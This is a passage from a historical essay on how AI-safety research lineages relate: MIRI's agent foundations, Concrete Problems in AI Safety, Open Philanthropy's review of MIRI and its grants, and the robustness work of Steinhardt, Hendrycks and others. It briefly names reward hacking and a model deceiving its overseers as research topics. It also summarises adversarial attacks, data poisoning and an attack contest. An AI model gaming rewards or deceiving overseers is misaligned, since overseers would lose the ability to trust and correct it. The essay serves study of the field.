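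On the rival reading, the agenda grew out of ordinary machine learning, and the paper mentions Bostrom mainly to distinguish its approach from his. That seems right for safe exploration and distribution shift. Amodei's interest in distribution shift came from accents and photographs, and the literature he used did not draw on MIRI's work. The paper also treats mistaken perception as a danger in its own right, whereas in 2013 Amodei had suggested that a mistaken picture of the world might keep an AI from becoming a threat. One of its examples is an agent that wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage of electricity in some region and overloads the power grid. The agent's goals are fine, but it has misread its inputs, as a classifier might.

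Three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" seem to restate earlier alignment concerns in machine-learning terms, and the other two seem to come from machine learning itself. That mixture doesn't place the paper in a separate lineage, though. Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt had all dealt with MIRI before 2016, and by stated motive and co-authorship they don't count as separate, even where their references look independent. They rejected a way of arguing about advanced AI but kept much of the concern behind it.

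Both audiences liked the paper. Amodei reported that even Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had often criticized fears about superintelligence, had praised its questions. A newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website that also carried news of MIRI called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". If the paper was a good translation between the two groups, both would be expected to approve of it, but people also tend to approve of sensible engineering problems whatever their source.

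Later work focused more on agents. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a post published with the paper, reported that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for RL. Amodei presented *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* as work on reward hacking and scalable supervision. *AI Safety Gridworlds* covered reward hacking and the remaining three problems. It illustrated distribution shift with a lake of lava that moved by one cell, whereas the 2016 paper had used examples involving accents and photographs.

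### Criticism from outside both traditions

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) objected that the 2016 paper looks for the causes of accidents in the wrong place. They cite nothing later than 2020, so the argument is probably older than the date suggests. They compared three of the five problems with real failures, and used two fatal crashes to examine safe exploration. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing outside a crosswalk. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in Florida because it couldn't tell the truck's white side from the sky.

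Both cars had a person who could have taken over. The Uber operator was looking at a phone, and managers rarely monitored operators' behaviour, though they had the means to. American investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". They found that the Tesla driver had relied too heavily on the autopilot, which did little to keep drivers engaged. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the safety features had worked technically, and that the failure lay in how people used them.

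They took a similar view of the other two problems. Their example for scalable supervision was a system that recommended cancer treatments, which IBM built with a Texas hospital at a cost of $62 million. Because privacy law ruled out training it on patients' records, it learned from guidelines and journal articles. When doctors changed how they treated lung cancer after a trial that included only four lung-cancer patients, the system's recommendations didn't change. On side effects, they objected that Amodei and colleagues considered only what an agent does and ignored harm from building it, such as the exploitation of badly paid workers who label disturbing pictures. They also questioned the assumption that designers mean well, since a company may knowingly sell a harmful product.

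The cases are well chosen to show that organizations matter, but they fit the paper's categories loosely. An RL agent explores by trying actions to see what happens, and neither car was doing that. Both crashes began when the car failed to recognize something in front of it, which has more to do with distribution shift, a problem Raji and Dobbe didn't examine. On that reading, the crashes are evidence that perception deserved more attention than it received in the paper's cleaning-robot example. Amodei and colleagues had also said that they were setting aside fairness, privacy and policy, all of which they supported, to concentrate on accidents.

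The criticism applies to classifier research as much as to research on agents, because both look for the fault inside the machine. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence. Dobbe himself studied control engineering at Delft and took his doctorate in the Berkeley department where Russell's group wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

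## What Open Philanthropy's advisers and grants show

Four of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* advised Open Philanthropy: Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy funded both agent-focused alignment and research on classifiers. Its grant pages usually give the amount, the recipient and the reason, and in 2016 it published a long account of what its advisers thought of MIRI's research. Readers can use these records to compare which researchers shared a funder and which shared ideas.

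Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Formally, it recommended grants, and Good Ventures supplied most of the money. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and claims to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security from 2015 onwards (Coefficient Giving, 2025). If that is also true of robustness research, a common funder might be good evidence of a common lineage.

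### The 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it another $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. But few people had the background to judge MIRI's work, so Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and arranged an unusually thorough review.

All five belonged to the agent foundations agenda. One was about reflective reasoning, in which a system reasons reliably about computations like its own. The other four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical claim that would take too long to check.

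Nobody can work out the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so it's sensible to say there's about a 10% chance that it's a 7. Ordinary probability theory rules out that answer, because the definition of π already determines the digit and the theory gives every logical consequence of what you accept a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. A utility maximizer, whether or not it uses neural networks, has the same difficulty whenever it can't finish calculating what an action would lead to, because it needs a probability for each outcome.

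Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the first four results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda could make advanced AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

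Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on theorem-proving software, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' discussion by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

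The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its own low estimate of the agenda's value "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable if someone pursued it effectively.

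This is good evidence against the stronger claim about steering, at least for these four people. They took the risks of advanced AI seriously and had looked closely at the mathematics of idealized agents, but doubted that this mathematics would help with neural networks. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a general picture of goal-pursuing agents shaped the field, because Christiano could think MIRI's theorems mostly irrelevant to deep learning and still spend the next year training RL agents from human preferences.

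The review also covered only part of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what another new employee might contribute and partly to avoid papers that Christiano had helped to write. None of the five results was about the shutdown problem or how to specify human values, which are both topics from the agent tradition. Dewey reported the following year that the advisers consistently found those topics more promising.

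Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Open Philanthropy thought its assessment might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on these risks for years while few others did. It also wanted more people and more varied thinking in the field, and hoped MIRI's new agenda on machine learning would turn out better. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

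Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with writing in depth about the value alignment problem since at least 2001, when few other people paid it much attention. The advisers and the staff who decided on the grant generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. So people who thought little of MIRI's methods still gave it credit for drawing attention to the problem. This suggests that researchers could reject agent foundations and still owe something to the people who worked on it, though it doesn't show that Olah or Amodei learned about the problem from MIRI.

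Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association with MIRI. A researcher with that fear would leave MIRI out of a paper even if MIRI's ideas had influenced them. Open Philanthropy named no examples, and the concern hardly applies to a 2004 paper on spam filters. But for papers from 2015 or later, a reference list without MIRI is slightly weaker evidence of a separate lineage than it seems.

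### MIRI's reply and the larger grant of 2017

In its public reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable and said the reviews were mostly in line with what it had predicted. It disagreed most about two papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which reviewers had thought unimportant. Those papers had led directly to logical induction, a result MIRI considered much more significant. It acknowledged that it might have explained the papers badly, or that their importance might have been impossible to see from the papers alone.

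Logical induction treats the probability of a mathematical claim as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose a reasoner keeps charging 10 cents for tickets on a series of claims that share an easily recognized pattern, and half the claims turn out to be true. Someone who buys every ticket will make an average profit of 40 cents on each, and their total profit will grow without limit. Under logical induction, a good reasoner sets its prices so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner in the example would have to notice the pattern and raise its price towards 50 cents, even if it couldn't yet prove any of the claims.

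Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, later said he wasn't surprised by the "inferential gap" between MIRI and three of the advisers, Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt. He meant that they lacked much of the background needed to follow MIRI's reasoning, because MIRI hadn't talked with them much about why it chose its problems. But he was surprised by the size of the gap with Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before and knew alignment research well.

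Soares took some of the blame. Dewey had asked how, specifically, an advanced AI would fail if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer. He later thought he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose its topics by working back from particular failures. Its researchers were trying to remove a more general confusion about what good reasoning is. Dewey's question would have suited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which does start from particular failures.

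The gap suggests that the advisers' contact with MIRI had not given them its view of the problem. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky for an afternoon in 2013, yet three years later Soares thought they were missing the reasons behind the agenda. Christiano had worked with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic of the four about its research. He may have understood it better, as Open Philanthropy suggested, or people already drawn to this kind of research may have been more likely to work with MIRI.

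It is more doubtful that the gap explains the negative reviews. Dewey had the relevant background, spent 100 hours on the question, and remained unconvinced. Simple disagreement seems at least as good an explanation.

In 2017 Dewey gave his own estimate of how much this kind of research would help. He understood MIRI to be arguing, roughly, that beyond some level of ability, people will no longer be able to correct an advanced AI. If they design it without a satisfying account of how it should reason and make decisions, they will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic. On his reading, MIRI concluded that people should work out such an account first.

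Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He thought there was about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build safe systems if it reached maturity and they did little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other approaches.

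He thought the most promising alternative was to train systems on human-generated data to reason and make decisions, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He did not suggest switching to research on how image classifiers work or why they fail. This fits the view that the core community mainly debated how to build a safe decision-maker, even when participants rejected MIRI's mathematics.

Dewey also counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers had become enthusiastic about its agenda. He knew this kind of evidence could mislead, because he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance that most professional philosophers had overlooked.

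Open Philanthropy then renewed its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected, with $3.75 million over three years. The grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget and, at $1.25 million a year, was two and a half times the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the grant. A machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants on AI risk by then, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

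The balance of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it had become more confident that the research had at least a small chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from everyone else's. A funder that reasons this way will deliberately support people who disagree with its advisers and with one another, so its grants are poor evidence that recipients share ideas with the advisers or each other.

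### Grants for robustness research

The largest early grant that covered robustness went to Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who had supervised Steinhardt's doctorate. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) records $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students, after a $25,000 grant to plan the proposal. Liang expected to spend about a fifth of his research time on some combination of four topics: resisting adversarial attacks, verifying that systems work as intended, training models to estimate their own uncertainty, and using ordinary language to specify rewards and goals. The last topic is close to what agent-focused researchers were working on.

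Liang thought the general principles behind this work were reasonably likely to be relevant to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He also hoped to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning related to those risks, which could bring more good researchers to the problem. Liang knew the reliability research well and still thought in 2017 that its connection to catastrophic risk needed explaining, which supports the view that the two subjects had developed separately.

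Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches mattered most. It still left his agenda open, and noted that he had once persuaded Dewey that a line of research Dewey had doubted was useful. Two technical advisers recommended the grant, though they disagreed with Liang and with each other about parts of the proposal. Ideas moved in both directions between Liang and Open Philanthropy, which did not require agreement to fund him.

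A $100,000 gift supported Dan Boneh, a professor of computer security at Stanford, and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy valued research on machine learning security because it studies how models perform in the worst case, and called the gift "a small nudge" to move the field in a useful direction. It described security as an area relevant to AI safety, which might suggest that it saw security as a neighbouring field.

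Steinhardt, by contrast, had advised Open Philanthropy before he received its money as a professor at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave $1,111,000 over three years for him to fund students working on robustness, value learning, ways of combining people's preferences, and other topics. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019) dates the award to December 2019, at the end of the period in dispute. Open Philanthropy separately agreed to pay $2,351 towards the technology costs of a study by Steinhardt and three others of how models perform under unforeseen kinds of attack.

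Open Philanthropy made many more robustness grants from 2021 on. The largest went to Mądry, whose group at MIT had already produced the field's standard formula. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", and used the same words for most of the other grants.

The 2021 recipients included several researchers at the start of their careers. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* (2026), a copy of the funder's record, dates Santurkar's grant to August 2021. Robin Jia's grant, which also covered inputs unlike the training data, dates from the same month, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021). Cihang Xie and Aditi Raghunathan later received further support, and Open Philanthropy's notices of those later grants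 date Xie's first grant to January 2021 and Raghunathan's to August 2021.

For comparison, Open Philanthropy had been funding research on agents at Berkeley since August 2016, when it helped Stuart Russell launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Open Philanthropy (2016) listed inverse reinforcement learning as one way CHAI might approach value alignment. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records additional funding for students and postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a project by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan on robots that misbehave because of wrongly specified objectives.

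The table leaves out the launch grant, the small contract and the later follow-up grants. "Mixed" means the recipient planned to work on robustness along with topics such as learning human values.

| Recipient | Subject | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Agents | $500,000 | 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
| Levine and Dragan, Berkeley | Agents | $1,450,016 | October 2017 | Open Philanthropy |
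| MIRI | Agents | $3,750,000 | 2017 | Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI, Berkeley | Agents | $200,000 | November 2019 | Good Ventures |
| Liang, Stanford | Mixed | $1,337,600 | May 2017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Steinhardt, Berkeley | Mixed | $1,111,000 | December 2019 | Good Ventures |
| Boneh and Tramèr, Stanford | Robustness | $100,000 | Before 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| Xie, Santa Cruz | Robustness | $265,000 | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
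| Mądry, MIT | Robustness | $1,430,000 | 2021 or later | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song, Berkeley | Robustness | $330,000 | 2021 or later | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner, Berkeley | Robustness | $330,000 | 2021 or later | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | Robustness | $330,000 | 2021 or later | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | Robustness | $330,792 | 2021 or later | Open Philanthropy |
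| Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | Robustness | $730,000 | 2021 or later | Open Philanthropy |
| Santurkar, Stanford | Robustness | $330,792 | August 2021 | Longterm Wiki |
| Jia, Southern California | Robustness | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Raghunathan, Berkeley | Robustness | $87,829 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |

### What the timing implies

The ten later robustness grants total about $4.5 million. Before 2020, the only grant in the table wholly for robustness was the $100,000 for Boneh and Tramèr, about 2% of the total for robustness. Including the full amounts of the two mixed grants, to Liang and Steinhardt, raises the early figure to about $2.5 million. That is an overestimate, because both grants also covered other topics and little of Steinhardt's money had arrived by the end of 2019.

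The 2021 grants came too late to have caused the research published between 2013 and 2019. Mądry's 2017 paper had other funders, and the field's founding papers came out before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Judged by funding, most of the early robustness researchers look separate from agent-focused alignment.

Open Philanthropy also seems to have found established research groups and funded their leading members and former students. Schmidt and Tsipras had co-written Mądry's 2017 paper, and Santurkar had co-written his group's 2019 paper on non-robust features. Grants to these three and Mądry make up $2.8 million of the $4.5 million. Jia and Raghunathan had been Liang's doctoral students, and Wagner had supervised Nicholas Carlini.

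The agent-focused grants in the table, by contrast, all date from before 2020 and total $5.9 million, excluding the money for CHAI's launch. MIRI alone received $4.25 million, well over the combined total for Liang, Steinhardt, Boneh and Tramèr. Someone who believes that agent framings shaped the field might cite these grants as evidence that they also influenced its funding.

The stated reasons for the grants offer only limited support for that. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it was one of the few organizations that already worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI and could use the money immediately. This favored agent-focused groups whether or not the funder found their framing convincing. Most of MIRI's money also came with explicit doubts about its research, whereas two advisers had been largely positive about Liang's.

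A change of staff may explain part of the later increase. Dewey alone investigated the grants to Liang, Boneh and Steinhardt. Catherine Olsson, who had written in 2019 about the motives for adversarial-examples research, investigated or helped to investigate the grants to Mądry, Song, Wagner, Kolter, Tsipras, Santurkar and Xie. A grantmaker who knew the field would have found it easier to identify good people in it. This is a simpler explanation than a sudden change in the alignment community's beliefs, though both could have happened.

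Large grants for graduate students and deep-learning projects also make the field look more unified in retrospect. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) records about $2.3 million over five years for eight doctoral students in machine learning. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $14.5 million by April 2022, more than three times the total of the ten later robustness grants.

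### Whether a shared funder makes a shared lineage

A shared funder is usually weak evidence of a shared research tradition. The National Science Foundation, for example, supports both geologists and computer scientists. Open Philanthropy's grants are harder to interpret because it was particularly concerned about advanced AI, employed people who understood the research, and wanted to build a field. It placed Mądry and MIRI in the same programme, "potential risks from advanced AI", but that was its own classification, which neither had to accept.

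Open Philanthropy also worked more closely with Liang than a government agency usually would. It planned a detailed discussion of his results about every six months, and shorter conversations perhaps once a month. It wanted him to discuss their disagreements with its advisers, other recipients and AI research organizations. It also planned to judge the grant partly by how well it brought students into the field. Students who joined Liang's group in 2018 could have learned about adversarial examples and catastrophic risk at the same time, from the same people, and might have seen the two subjects as part of a single tradition from the start.

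Such grants can therefore create a shared lineage, even if they aren't evidence that one existed before. Better evidence would be that recipients changed what they studied after getting the money, rather than just hiring another student for the same project. For example, a robustness researcher might have begun asking how a model could deceive its overseers. The evidence would be stronger if the idea came from another recipient.

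Researchers who shared a university or a funder did not necessarily share a lineage. At Berkeley, Open Philanthropy eventually funded Russell's centre, Levine and Dragan's work on robots, Steinhardt's work on a mix of topics, and Song's and Wagner's research on adversarial robustness. But Wagner had worked on computer security since the 1990s, before MIRI existed.

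## Researchers and teams that worked in both areas

Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks, who also worked at Berkeley, are harder to assign to one lineage than Wagner. Both became known for research on unreliable classifiers, but before they published any of it, Steinhardt had spent years arguing about advanced AI and Hendrycks had probably chosen to work on AI safety.

### Steinhardt and worst-case guarantees

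Steinhardt's early writing appeared on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many of its readers believed that good reasoning is Bayesian, which means giving every hypothesis a probability and updating the probabilities as evidence comes in. Steinhardt's first essay on the subject, *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, treated Bayesian and frequentist methods as tools for different jobs. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, from early 2014, he defended frequentist methods outright. He said that two years earlier he had been firmly convinced that Bayesian methods were superior, and that losing this conviction had been life-altering.

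His favourite counterexample was online learning. Suppose you bet on horse races after seeing how N other people have bet. You give each person a weight, cut the weight whenever their advice loses money, and bet according to the weighted average. Your regret is how much more you lose than the best of the N people. If the loss on each race is between 0 and 1, a standard result keeps your average regret after T races below

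√(ln N / 2T).

With a billion advisers, the bound is about 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.03 after 10,000. It holds even if someone fixes the races to hurt you, because the proof assumes nothing about where the results come from. Robustness researchers later wanted a similar guarantee for image classifiers that covers the worst case as well as the typical one.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with his 2013 example of an AI that ends up covering the world in smiley faces. He doubted that any guarantee based on past behaviour could deal with it. Steinhardt answered that the problem probably wouldn't arise, since any agent near human level would be robust to a change of context. Another reader objected that changes of context cause people to make mistakes all the time.

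Steinhardt also sketched a solution in case he was wrong. The AI would have an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty of perhaps 0.001 units of utility. It would ask whenever a serious mistake was possible, and the penalty would eventually encourage it to act alone. Yudkowsky proposed a Bayesian AI that asks its programmers about ambiguous cases, so the two disagreed more about foundations than about the remedy. The idea that a system should be able to decline to make a decision came up again in research on classifiers.

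Steinhardt was already advising Open Philanthropy by March 2015, according to its *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*. That August, Open Philanthropy (2015) asked him whether any computer security research might matter little in the near term but a great deal once AI was much more capable. Open Philanthropy was therefore considering security as a subject for AI-risk research two years before its grant to Percy Liang, Steinhardt's supervisor.

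Steinhardt explained his own views that year in an essay for other researchers, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. In the first part, which doesn't involve agents, he argued that AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge and that machine learning fell short because its models were opaque, hard to divide into parts, fragile and hard to predict. He cited a program for recognizing names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset but 58% accurate on another that looked much the same.

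He then asked whether AI needs precautions beyond ordinary engineering, and tentatively said yes. The catastrophes he considered possible included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, and a highly capable AI that pursues too narrow a goal. He expected control to be difficult partly because AI might be "agent-like", with a much larger range of possible behaviour than a bridge. Another reason he gave was almost exactly Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but may never correct its values.

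Steinhardt might have found that argument elsewhere, and he credits Bostrom in the essay with a related thesis while rejecting its strongest form. Still, he seems to have taken something from a meeting where he disagreed with much of what he heard. He also knew this literature well. Of the essay's 20 references, 14 concern the risks or safety of advanced AI, including work by Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as MIRI's agenda. He thanked both Liang and Nate Soares of MIRI for comments.

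Steinhardt's robustness papers came later. In 2017 he, Pang Wei Koh and Liang studied data poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to the training set. They raised the error rate of a classifier of film reviews from 12% to 23% by adding 3% more data. In 2018 Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and proved that no attacker who changed each pixel by at most 0.1 could push its error rate above 35%. Mądry's group had reported much better accuracy against larger changes, but only for the attacks they tried. Raghunathan and colleagues accepted a higher error rate in return for a proof that covers every attack of that size, much like the guarantee for the horse races.

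Steinhardt also worked with Daniel Kang, Yi Sun, Hendrycks and Tom Brown on a 2019 paper about unforeseen attacks. Open Philanthropy paid the project's small computing bill. They invented attacks that add fog, snow or the blocky distortions of a compressed image, in whatever pattern most disrupts the network's classification. Training a network against one or several kinds of attack did not make it robust to other kinds.

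The earlier essays make it hard to group Steinhardt with Mądry, even though none of these papers needs an agent or a utility function. He also had ties to alignment researchers outside his research. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2016 and 2017 he taught machine learning at SPARC, a summer programme for school students, where his co-authors Christiano and Schulman taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and optimization. He later studied both robustness and reward hacking as a professor at Berkeley, according to *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, an interview on the podcast of the AI company Imbue.

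### Hendrycks and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks was an undergraduate at the University of Chicago when he wrote his first influential paper on safety. He later credited 80,000 Hours with interesting him in the subject, though he doesn't call himself an advocate of effective altruism. His account doesn't give an exact date, but a paper from October 2016 shows that he had chosen to work on safety by then.

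That paper, "A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks", which he wrote with Kevin Gimpel, asks whether a classifier can tell when an input is unlike its training data. A classifier usually turns its raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax formula,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities and treated a low value as a warning. If a classifier for cats, foxes and dogs gives scores of 5, 1 and 0, the largest probability is about 0.98. If the scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, it is about 0.41, and the system might refer the image to a person.

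The probabilities are misleading if you take them literally. A classifier trained only on handwritten digits gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%. But it usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so the comparison still worked. Hendrycks and Gimpel scored the method by the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing. It was about 95% when they mixed photographs of scenes into CIFAR-10, and about 85% when they mixed letters into the digits. They called the method a baseline because they hoped others would beat it, and many researchers have since tried.

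Hendrycks and Gimpel said that estimating when a model is wrong is of great concern to AI safety, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had come out four months earlier. In it, Amodei and colleagues had asked for systems that can detect when they are doing badly on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, an undergraduate outside that group, made a simple first attempt at this problem, which was the one on their agenda closest to classifier research. But Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also gives a medical example of harm, in which a system should have referred a difficult case to a doctor, so it doesn't show that Hendrycks was already worried about catastrophe.

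Hendrycks's next major contribution was ImageNet-C, a benchmark he published in 2019 with Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher whom Steinhardt's 2015 essay had named among the participants in the debate about AI risk. They damaged the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet, a large standard collection, in 15 ways, such as blur, snow, static and heavy compression, each at five strengths, which made 75 versions of every picture. The benchmark measures robustness to accidental damage rather than to an attacker, because they did not choose the damage to fool a particular network. Researchers who use it are not supposed to train on the same kinds of damage.

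Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each network with AlexNet, the classifier that had started the deep-learning boom in 2012. For each kind of damage they calculated

corruption error = network's total error over the five strengths / AlexNet's total error over the same five,

and averaged the result over all 15 kinds. ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, scored 76.7%, so it made about a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged pictures. But it also made far fewer mistakes on clean ones (23.9% compared with 43.5%), and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how much each network got worse.

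Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 40% to 80% when it snows, and a newer network's rises from 20% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or about 78%, which is better than AlexNet's. But its error rate rose by 42 points and AlexNet's by 40, so its score on the relative measure is 42/40, or 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. ResNet-50's real relative score was also 105%, so several years of rapid progress on clean pictures had done almost nothing to reduce the extra errors caused by image damage.

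That finding matters to anyone who expects reliability to improve with ability, as Steinhardt had in his reply to Yudkowsky. But it covers only one task and a few generations of networks, and later networks trained on far more data did better.

Hendrycks became Steinhardt's student at Berkeley, where Dawn Song also supervised him. In 2021 he and Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Carlini, who worked on classifier robustness, and Schulman, who had made his name in RL. The paper divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the risks of deployment. Alignment, which was nearly the whole subject for agent-focused researchers, was one of these four areas, and Hendrycks's early work on unfamiliar inputs belonged to another.

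By the following year he was writing openly about human extinction. He and Mazeika (2022) explained how to judge whether research reduces existential risk, including the risk that people will build systems more powerful than themselves. They used hazard analysis, which engineers apply to dangerous industrial processes, so even here he drew more on safety engineering than on decision theory. He also helped found the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These later views make it more likely that he had catastrophe in mind in 2016, but his concerns may have grown since then, and his early papers are consistent with either possibility.

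### A contest with birds and bicycles

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) was a forerunner of the 2019 paper on unforeseen attacks and involved even more of these people. It proposed a contest between people who build classifiers and people who try to fool them. Five of the six organizers, including Ian Goodfellow and Catherine Olsson, worked at Google Brain. The sixth, Christiano, was by then at OpenAI and had recently led the work on training RL agents from human preferences.

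The task is to say whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Attackers may submit any picture, including a new photograph or a scene made on a computer, as long as at least three human judges all agree that it clearly shows one and not the other. The defending model answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and the defense fails if the model gives a single wrong answer on a valid picture. Attackers get the model's code and weights, so defenders can't rely on secrecy.

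Each model must also label at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary pictures without a mistake, because a model that always abstained would never be wrong. It could decline the rest, along with everything an attacker sends. A model that meets these rules would therefore be something like Steinhardt's AI that queries its programmer. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and the other half would go to successful attackers.

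Brown and colleagues wanted to get away from the usual ε-ball around a known picture. They calculated how little of the space of possible pictures such balls cover. A picture of 229 by 229 pixels has 52,441 of them. If each can take 256 values and an attacker can reach only 32 of those, the balls around 40,152 test pictures contain at most

40,152 × (32/256)^52,441

of all possible pictures, or about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. (Their paper gives a much larger fraction, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic, but it makes no practical difference.) Nearly all of that space is meaningless noise, so the figure exaggerates what the usual research ignored. It does show that a model could be perfectly robust inside every ball and still fail on pictures a person would find easy.

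In a warm-up round, the organizers tested models against three fixed attacks. One ordinary network labelled every clean photograph correctly but got 1.6% right under an attack that slightly changed the pixels. Another baseline, a digit classifier trained by Mądry's method, scored zero when an attacker could rotate and shift the digits. According to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind submitted a model in December 2019 that scored 100% on every warm-up test for birds and bicycles. In April 2020 the organizers were still checking that result and preparing the real contest, which seems never to have opened.

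The contest's link to safety is explicit but modest. Brown and colleagues thought that systems that never make a confident mistake would prevent attacks and also accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to see a person or a home assistant sending a private message to the wrong contact. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), the public announcement, mentioned medicine, chemistry and agriculture. Neither text mentions advanced AI, and none of the paper's 16 references is about AI risk, even though Christiano had worked with MIRI and had his own reasons to care about how advanced systems behave in the worst case.

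Olsson's career connects more of the groups in this history than anyone else's. Within about four years, she worked on both classifier subjects, robustness and interpretability, and chose grants for robustness research. She left a doctoral programme in neuroscience, worked at OpenAI, and then joined Google Brain as a research engineer. In 2018 she wrote a guide for 80,000 Hours on how engineers could move into AI safety and robustness. In a 2019 essay on motives, she asked researchers to say whether they were defending against a real threat or working on an unsolved scientific problem, since the two call for different experiments. She then joined Open Philanthropy, where she investigated many of the robustness grants, and the contest's code moved from Google's account to Open Philanthropy's. She later went to Anthropic, where she was first author on the 2022 interpretability paper about induction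 heads.

### From images to opponents

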